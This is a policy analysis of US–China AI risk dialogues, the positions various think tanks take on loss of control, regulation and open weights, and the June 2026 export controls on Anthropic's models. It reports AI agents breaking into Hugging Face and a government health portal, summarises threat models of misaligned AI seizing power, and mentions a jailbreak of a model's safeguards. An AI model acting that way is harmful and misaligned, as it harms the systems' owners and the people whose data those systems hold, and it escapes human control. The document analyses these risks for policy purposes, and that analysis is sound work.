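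Much of the influence should come afterwards, when participants talk privately to officials and employers at home. R. David Edelman, a former government official who takes part in talks with Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue. They therefore rely on outsiders for ideas, he said, which they can adopt or ignore with "total deniability". This makes the talks safer for governments, but it also means an idea can reach a minister without leaving a public record.

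### Three series on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent scientists. The first took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Its statement called for coordinated global action against unacceptable risks from AI. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Heide, who signed eleven days before he and his colleagues published their advice.

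At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek to increase its own power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things. Some signatories came from companies, according to IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the meeting, is a leading developer and receives money from the central government and the city. Meetings followed in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

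Agreeing on a red line still leaves many details to be worked out. A ban on self-improvement, for example, does not specify how much of a company's research its AI systems may do before they cross the line. Other joint documents are even less specific. In an October 2025 consensus text on the digital economy, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), both delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone.

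The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) since about 2019. The two teams met regularly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The transcript of a public event in January 2025 (Brookings, 2025) gives an idea of who is involved. The speakers included Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

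Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers spend little time on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. Brookings and Tsinghua chose the subject anyway, and talks could also prevent the most harm here, by averting a misunderstanding between armed forces. Ryan Hass of Brookings describes progress as "jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing.

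Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, runs a more public series. It held forums on the safety of advanced AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 and July 2025, with Chinese and foreign speakers. A public forum cannot offer the same confidentiality, but the conference gives visitors a reason to travel and a chance to meet privately. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, explains that two former American security officials and an IAPS researcher planned to use the 2026 conference to continue their work on loss of control over AI.

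Chinese institutes want different things from such contacts. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the United States could lead the way to effective governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objected to a closed club of a few technological powers and warned that China would not accept risk-assessment rules written by the United States alone.

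### Could Britain mediate?

On 11 September 2025, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group, a London think tank, held a closed roundtable on Britain's place in international AI policy. Between 10 and 15 experts met under the Chatham House Rule to discuss partnerships with the United States, China and middle powers, and whether Britain could mediate between Washington and Beijing. GovAI's annual report lists the topics but not the conclusions.

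Britain had some claim to the role because the United States and China had both signed the declaration at its 2023 Bletchley summit. But Britain is a close American ally, and Guest and colleagues warn that experts from such countries can make a dialogue feel skewed against China. Eight months after the roundtable, the American and Chinese presidents agreed at their own summit to resume official talks. Britain may have better prospects hosting unofficial meetings.

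### What talks can achieve, and what can go wrong

Dialogues can give experts a shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese speaker and an American can agree on "AI safety" while one is thinking of accidents and the other of espionage. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts write glossaries together, a practice that seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate on nuclear security. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* lists terminology among the subjects of recent talks, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

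A joint statement can also correct each side's mistaken beliefs about the other. If American and Chinese developers each expect the other to skip precautions, both may skip them. A statement showing that experts in both countries are worried weakens that excuse, though it does not show that either country's developers will take precautions.

Unofficial dialogues could also provide early warning. Xiao has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Experts who know each other could ask questions quickly, but they could not order anyone to shut a system down or confirm what their government knew. Godek and Elmgren therefore propose a standing official forum in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss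 safety at sea.

The most obvious danger is that participants leak technical knowledge. Research on making AI safe overlaps with research on making it more capable, so a scientist may find it hard to explain one without the other. A leak could speed up AI development and give more people access to dangerous methods. Employers who fear leaks may not let their staff attend. Guest and colleagues advise participants to discuss concepts rather than technical details. IAPS also identifies the risk that someone unintentionally reveals what their side's systems can do.

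Warnings about catastrophic AI can also backfire. Guest and colleagues repeatedly saw such warnings make people keener for their own group to build it. And participants can lose influence at home by meeting a rival. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

Dialogues can also give false reassurance, which is harder to notice. A scientist may sincerely support a red line but have no power over their employer, let alone their country's army. The IAPS study advises organisers to make these limits clear so that participants do not feel betrayed later. Outsiders reading a joint statement need the same caution, because the signatories' beliefs do not show what their governments will do.

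### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. ITU's report claims that unofficial talks have informed official negotiations, but the source it cites is a paper on promising topics for US–China dialogues, not a record of any negotiation.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been discussing AI and national security for about five years by then, so they could have influenced the statement, but official talks could have too. The two governments recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Concordia AI's newsletter credits that meeting with producing the nuclear agreement.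 Hass, however, calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

The United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves in 2022 to keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the American government did not need experts to suggest the idea. China agreed to it in 2024. Unofficial talks may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with the commitment, but no public document shows this, and only timing and subject matter link the talks to China's agreement.

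### The official dialogue of 2026

The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a concern that Edelman says Chinese experts share. The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

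When Xi visited Washington that month, the governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a reader could take the American version to exclude all existing systems. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

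Experts had published many proposals for the dialogue. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao recommended cooperation in narrow areas, including communication about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to make the nuclear agreement more detailed and extend it to other nuclear powers. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander favoured a modest exchange of technical practices, with technical experts in both delegations. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

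| Proposal | Proposed by | Announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao; Godek and Elmgren | Agreed in September |
| Exchanges on testing models | Xiao; MacCarthy and Schonander | Among the aims Bessent stated in November |
| A more detailed nuclear agreement with more countries | Sun | No, but Bessent reported a spoken agreement on military decisions |
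| Joint or parallel exercises | Xiao | No |
| Talks on the pace of development | Center for American Progress | No |

The incident channel is the closest match. Xiao proposed it four months before the governments agreed to it, and she takes part in the talks with Brookings, so timing is not the only link. But she also published the idea, so officials could have read it without any dialogue. They might well have thought of a hotline themselves after recent attacks by AI agents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

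The governments have since made a broader but less formal promise about human control. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

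The two governments also still have to work out the incident channel. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent still described creating it as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, such duties so far come mainly from state laws. The governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

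The two governments scheduled their next session for 27 November. Unofficial experts could help by drafting a threshold for notification and testing it on past incidents, since either government could reject their draft without withdrawing an official offer.

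## How the two kinds of institute compare on long-term risk and regulatory cooperation

The official talks between Washington and Beijing cover incidents, model testing and military decisions, but set no limit on how powerful AI may become. Whether governments should want one depends on which danger they consider greater, and the institutes that advise them disagree about that. The institutes also disagree about whether to regulate developers at home, how to treat China, whether states should align their rules or agree limits on AI itself, and whether developers should release model weights openly. Anyone who has the weights, which are a model's trained parameters, can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

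Documents from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of each institute's outlook, but not everyone on staff necessarily shares the views in them. CNAS and CSIS take no institutional positions on policy, so their papers express only the authors' views.

### Which harm, and how soon?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is the most pessimistic. It did technical research on AI safety for two decades before turning towards policy in 2023. Its researchers Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. They regard loss of control as the default outcome, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and take power from humanity, probably causing human extinction.

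GovAI also studies extreme risks but describes them in more familiar terms. In his introduction to GovAI's 2025 report, Garfinkel gives economic dislocation and threats to national security as examples of what the public needs protection from. For 2026 GovAI planned to publish threat models describing how people could use AI to attack the electrical grid, commit cybercrime, spread computer worms, and carry out chemical and explosive attacks. GovAI's planned work on the automation of AI research is closer to MIRI's concern, because systems that improve themselves could become harder to control.

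IAPS has recently concentrated on hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from general release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat it as a national security risk that requires urgent action. The paper cited a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, and an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. At the British rate, a seven-month lead would make American models about 3.4 times as capable (2^1.75), but Chinese developers could still have a model like Mythos before the end of 2026.

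CSIS proposes much the same timetable. Its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says every business that uses software should strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. A risk-focused institute and a geopolitics-focused one therefore agree on the harm cyberattacks could do and on how soon to act.

CNAS has also taken up misalignment, in which a model develops goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Institutes like MIRI were once the main ones to study the subject, but in March CNAS (2026) published a paper on it. CNAS points out that misalignment can arise from training, without the enemy tampering that armed forces already know how to guard against, and may grow worse as systems become more capable. It cites a 1991 software error in a Patriot missile battery that let an Iraqi missile through, killing 28 American soldiers. MIRI fears that misaligned AI will end human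 control altogether, while the CNAS paper is about AI that fails or misbehaves when used for national security.

In a February 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence, RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed the fears of both kinds of institute together. AI might give one country a decisive weapon, shift the balance of national power, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own beyond human control, and competition to develop it might make the world unstable. Mitre and Predd wanted the US government to prepare for all five possibilities rather than plan for only one.

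The AI Now Institute objects to this way of thinking. Its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treats talk of approaching general intelligence as a mythology that helps large technology companies attract money and avoid scrutiny. The institute puts first the harms already happening to workers, to people whom automated systems judge, and to a public that depends on a few firms. From this standpoint, MIRI and CNAS both make the mistake of asking officials to plan for extraordinary future machines, because officials then turn for advice to the companies that say they are building them.

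### Regulation at home and China

GovAI's researchers favour regulating the most advanced developers but want the rules to stay adaptable. Their report on British policy proposed a flexible regulator that works from general principles. Another GovAI paper recommended supervision, the continuing oversight that bank regulators practise, as a way to manage risk without stopping innovation.

IAPS puts more weight on help from the security agencies. *After Mythos*, its 2026 set of recommendations, proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA) extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and the data centres that hold their models, and help them detect threats. Taking part would be voluntary. IAPS also wants more research on tamper-resistant hardware. Developers could welcome all of this, because the government would be protecting their property.

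*Prepared, Not Paralyzed: Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, presents safety as a means to national strength, whereas MIRI puts safety first and holds that leadership may have to give way. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, written for CSIS, William Reinsch, a former head of export controls, accepts that uncontrolled, unregulated access to AI is dangerous. But he has little faith in controls that officials impose on companies, or in technical fixes that companies promise to officials.

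The risk-focused institutes disagree about China. MIRI's plan needs China as a partner, because a halt that China ignored would fail. IAPS calls China an adversary, wants more intelligence on how it develops and uses AI, and estimates that the Chinese AI sector is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. IAPS staff have also advised organisers of talks with Chinese experts. Gathering intelligence is compatible with supporting talks, since governments have often spied on rivals while negotiating with them.

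CNAS studies China mainly as a source of danger. Most recently, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) examines the national security risks of China's advanced AI. Reinsch compares the contest with China to a marathon, which a runner can win by going faster or by tripping the other runner. He thinks going faster has always been the better answer.

Eric Schmidt, who chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), has proposed a third way to treat China. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to sabotage any country that tried to seize a dominant lead in AI, and hoped this threat would deter every country from trying. The paper expresses their views, not SCSP's, but it shows that the chairman of an institute devoted to American competitiveness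 has moved far from simply wanting the United States to win.

### Common rules or common limits?

Two governments can align their rules by requiring the same safety test or accepting each other's results. A developer that passes the test can then release its model. A limit would instead forbid some models altogether, perhaps by capping the computation that anyone may use for training.

Most of GovAI's international work concerns regulatory alignment, including its part in the EU's Code of Practice and the OECD survey on thresholds. Participants in this kind of work have to agree on which tests are worth running, but they can disagree about the risk of extinction.

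Barnett and Scher of MIRI want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and stop it on demand, including ways to track advanced chips. The world would later use it to impose a Halt, a possibly decades-long global moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to resume. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction argument should want the Off Switch, because the same powers would help against terrorism and other threats.

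Barnett and Scher compared this plan with three alternatives and rated the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
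| Threat of Sabotage: countries deter one another, as in Schmidt's paper | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with bad values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. A Halt scores at least as well as every alternative on the other three risks, so the ratings favour it even for someone who ignores loss of control. But the ratings are for a Halt that works, and Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. If one country secretly kept training, the risks of war and of lock-in under that country's government could be much higher than the table suggests. A security analyst could therefore accept most of these ratings and still reject the plan.

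Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, takes a position between alignment and a halt. Its *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls for a minimum of global governance, including shared monitoring, emergency communication between governments and technical "kill switches" for models. Because the United States is unreliable and its rivalry with China makes consensus hard, the paper advises regional groups and middle powers to start without either country. They could share evidence and prepare for a crisis, but they could not halt development in Silicon Valley or Hangzhou.

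### Open weights

Barnett and Scher oppose the open release of highly capable models because they expect it to drastically increase the danger from terrorists. GovAI researchers made a more qualified case in a 2023 paper on open-sourcing, arguing that the risks of releasing some future models might outweigh the benefits, and that in that case developers should withhold the weights, at least at first.

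The America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank founded by former Trump officials, shares this fear. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* warns that open-weight systems catch up with the frontier in three months on average, and that neither developers nor the government can then limit their use. Defenders have only that long to prepare. The institute also says that AI companies are poorly protected against theft and sabotage.

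Its figure of three months is hard to reconcile with IAPS's estimate that China is seven to eight months behind, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The two estimates may use different tests or dates. Still, one is more than twice the other, so they are a weak basis for deciding how long the United States could safely wait.

In an April 2025 essay on her own site, Helen Toner of CSET argued against treating dangerous AI capabilities like nuclear weapons, whose spread governments try to stop. She preferred using the months between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to strengthen defences. If she is right, these capabilities will spread with or without open weights, and the argument over open weights is about how long that takes.

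IAPS demands stronger protection of model weights against theft, which leaves open whether developers should publish them. The two issues are connected, because guarding a secret model against Chinese spies achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable one.

The following table brings these positions together. A dash marks a question on which an institute's view would be a guess.

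| Institute and date | Main harm | Developers at home | China | Between states | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, May 2025 | Loss of control, this decade or next | Restrict, and eventually halt | Needed for a halt | Enforced limits | Too dangerous for highly capable models |
| GovAI, early 2026 | Security threats and economic disruption | Flexible regulation | Studies cooperation | Mostly aligned rules | — |
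| IAPS, 2026 | Cyberattacks, within months | Voluntary work with security agencies | Adversary to watch | — | Protect weights from theft |
| CSET's Toner, April 2025 | Misuse as capabilities spread | — | — | — | Expect spread and prepare |
| RAND, February 2025 | Five dangers, including loss of control | — | Rival in an unstable race | — | — |
| CNAS, March 2026 | AI that fails in national security use | — | Source of security risk | — | — |
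| CSIS's Reinsch, mid-2026 | Technology reaching rivals, or lost American leadership | Some control, with low expectations | Outrun it | — | — |
| SCSP's Schmidt, March 2025 | Rival dominance, terrorism, loss of control | — | Deter it | Limits through mutual threat | Keep dangerous weights from terrorists |
| AI Now, June 2025 | Corporate power, already here | Strict regulation | Rejects the race as an excuse | — | — |

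### Is it worse to fall behind or to lose control?

Behind these positions lie two arguments about what cooperation costs. The case for competing runs as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. China would use that advantage to harm other countries.
3. China would not slow down in return for American restraint, or would cheat.
4. American developers can move fast and still control their systems.

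On these premises, any agreement that slows the United States is costly. The case for limits starts elsewhere:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Competition leaves less time to find out and rewards companies that skip precautions.
3. Loss of control would harm the winner of the race as much as the loser.
4. Rivals could agree to limits and check that each side keeps them.

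If these premises hold, racing is harmful. The first two premises of both lists are compatible, and many people who work on AI policy probably believe all four, so their choice depends on the probabilities they assign.

Let L be the damage from losing control of AI and B the damage from falling behind a rival. Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control by x, compared with a joint limit, and that the limit raises the chance of falling behind by y. Racing is the better choice only if

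y × B > x × L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing adds 8 percentage points to the chance of losing control, and that the limit adds 30 points to the chance of falling behind because the rival might cheat. Racing is then better if falling behind is more than about 27% (8 ÷ 30) as bad as losing control. If good inspections cut the 30 points to 5, racing is better only if falling behind is more than 1.6 times as bad as losing control, which is hard to believe if losing control means extinction. But if racing adds only a tenth of a point to the chance of losing control, it is better even with good inspections whenever falling behind is more than 2% as bad. Two people can therefore agree about how bad each outcome would be and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how much racing adds to the chance of losing control or how much the limit adds to the chance of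 falling behind.

The CNAS paper points out that misalignment can arise without an adversary, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both are evidence against assuming that x, the added danger of losing control, is zero. Neither shows that control will become impossible, since people stopped those agents and learned from what they did. MIRI's claim is about systems that do not yet exist, so present incidents can make it more or less plausible but cannot settle it.

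If the United States is seven or eight months ahead of China, it could pause alone for that long before China caught up. MIRI expects the necessary research to take perhaps decades, so that lead would be far too short, and its plan makes sense only if rivals stop too. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but it refused to pause alone in case the "least cautious" caught up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

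Training a leading model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which a country cannot easily hide, and this makes verification easier. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, for instance if better methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips. They also leave open many basic questions, such as which computers inspectors would need to watch during a halt.

The case for competing assumes that a lead in AI would bring a large strategic advantage, which is uncertain. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, IAPS expects countries that can use the best models widely to gain a significant strategic edge. MIRI's researchers doubt that a government could easily turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and count that step among the hard parts of a national project. If a lead brings only a modest advantage, the case for racing weakens,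 whatever one thinks about loss of control.

AI Now rejects the choice itself, arguing that the supposed race serves American companies, which cite China whenever they want subsidies or fewer rules. Some companies have lobbied this way. But a claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and AI Now's argument would not reassure a government that had good evidence of a Chinese lead in cyberattacks.

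### Why the two kinds sound more alike

Security-minded and risk-focused institutes now both write about catastrophic risk and national power. GovAI's plans for 2026 included studying American competitiveness and how states use AI, including for military purposes. MIRI addresses its research agenda partly to "the US National Security community". According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, proposals from IAPS, CSET and CNAS all call for better channels for sharing information about AI risks between government and industry. IAPS wants a single federal office to collect such information, and CSET wants the government to share intelligence with developers.

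Support for controls on AI chips is the clearest case of agreement for different reasons. Many geopolitics-focused analysts want the controls to preserve an American lead. MIRI is interested in chips because governments could use them to enforce a moratorium. Others who worry about long-term risk hope a lead will give careful developers more time.

These reasons would lead to different policies if China ever offered to negotiate. A government that wanted to keep its lead would keep its chip controls even if China accepted limits. One that wanted a halt might relax some controls in exchange for inspections, and would have to let inspectors into American data centres too. The present coalition can avoid choosing between these policies as long as China makes no such offer.

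New evidence probably explains part of the convergence. Mythos gave defence analysts a concrete reason to worry about a model's capabilities, and CNAS based its paper on recent research into the behaviour of leading models. But some institutes seem to have changed their vocabulary more than their conclusions, which suggests that evidence isn't the only cause. IAPS, for example, can justify the same recommendation, protecting model weights, either as a defence against China or as a way to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

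Funding may also have contributed. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS a grant in 2022, well before the paper on misalignment, and the money could have helped build the team that took up such subjects. But the America First Policy Institute, which is politically distant from Open Philanthropy's donors, also warns about terrorists obtaining advanced AI, so a security think tank can reach such conclusions without a donor interested in long-term risk.

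Washington's preferences are the best-fitting explanation for the changes at risk-focused institutes. The Trump administration talks about winning and national security, and its June 2026 order gave security agencies the main role in testing models. An institute that wants officials to listen has good reason to use the same terms. GovAI's new work on competitiveness, like its earlier turn to the AI Action Plan, could reflect a wish to please officials or to be useful to them. One test would be whether GovAI publishes a finding the administration dislikes on one of its new subjects.

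### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a few trusted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

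Accounts of the motive differ. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, because he considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department later told Congress that the decision rested on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, according to S&P Global.

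On 26 June the government let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls completely but reserved the right to reconsider.

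Most published reactions to the order were critical, although both kinds of institute had reasons to approve of it. The order kept a powerful model away from China and let the government stop a company from offering a model it considered unsafe.

The Center for AI Safety, a risk-focused non-profit, was the most sympathetic. It noted that Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too risky for the public, and that if people could easily break Fable's safeguards, Fable might be a danger that would prompt the government to act in any other industry. It added that a government willing to block a model for its hacking abilities could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. This would bring export-style powers close to the kind of limit that MIRI wants. The centre's director, Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which is a possible conflict of interest in the centre's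 judgement of Fable.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also wants strong rules for AI but criticised the order. He warned that when improvised decisions replace clear standards, America could lose its lead and still let dangerous technology through. Carson was indirectly connected to the dispute because Anthropic helps fund Public First Action, which he co-founded.

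At CSIS, Reinsch saw the case as another example of an old problem, in which weak controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones drive foreign customers to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. He said he had seen this happen with technologies including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better safeguards but thought no such fix would last. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, similarly argued that American export controls are based on an overestimate of how unique American technology is.

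Chatham House was more worried about allies. The EU had gained access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. The ban also shut out foreign AI security institutes, which could otherwise have tested the models and shared what they found. The institute thinks restricting a model just before or after release does not slow development of the next one. The ban therefore weakened regulatory cooperation by shutting out the countries most willing to cooperate on safety, without bringing the slower progress MIRI wants.

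Hanna Dohmen of CSET told The Verge it was "an open question" whether the order stretched existing rules, according to AIChief. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers and sends users only text, so it is unclear what the company was exporting. Congress was already considering how to extend export controls to computing that foreigners use remotely.

Several critics accused the government of using its power arbitrarily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, both sceptical of AI regulation, feared that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said that the government's requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself". Later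 that month, the White House asked for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to be restricted.

The Stimson Center, a security think tank, came closest to AI Now's view of power. Its *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. It also warned that officials might spend money and attention on keeping models away from attackers when they should be repairing vulnerable systems. The letter of 26 June lends some support to the warning about concentrated power, because for four days officials decided which organisations could use the strongest tool for finding software flaws.

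These reactions differ more clearly on how the government should use its power than on which danger is greater. The Center for AI Safety and Carson, like Anthropic, want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Reinsch, CEPA and Chatham House doubt that such controls work for long. A few statements, most by individuals, cannot represent two families of institutes, and a China hawk might have defended the order. But the fear of falling behind did not reliably lead to support for keeping a powerful model at home. That fear is one of Reinsch's reasons for opposing strict controls.
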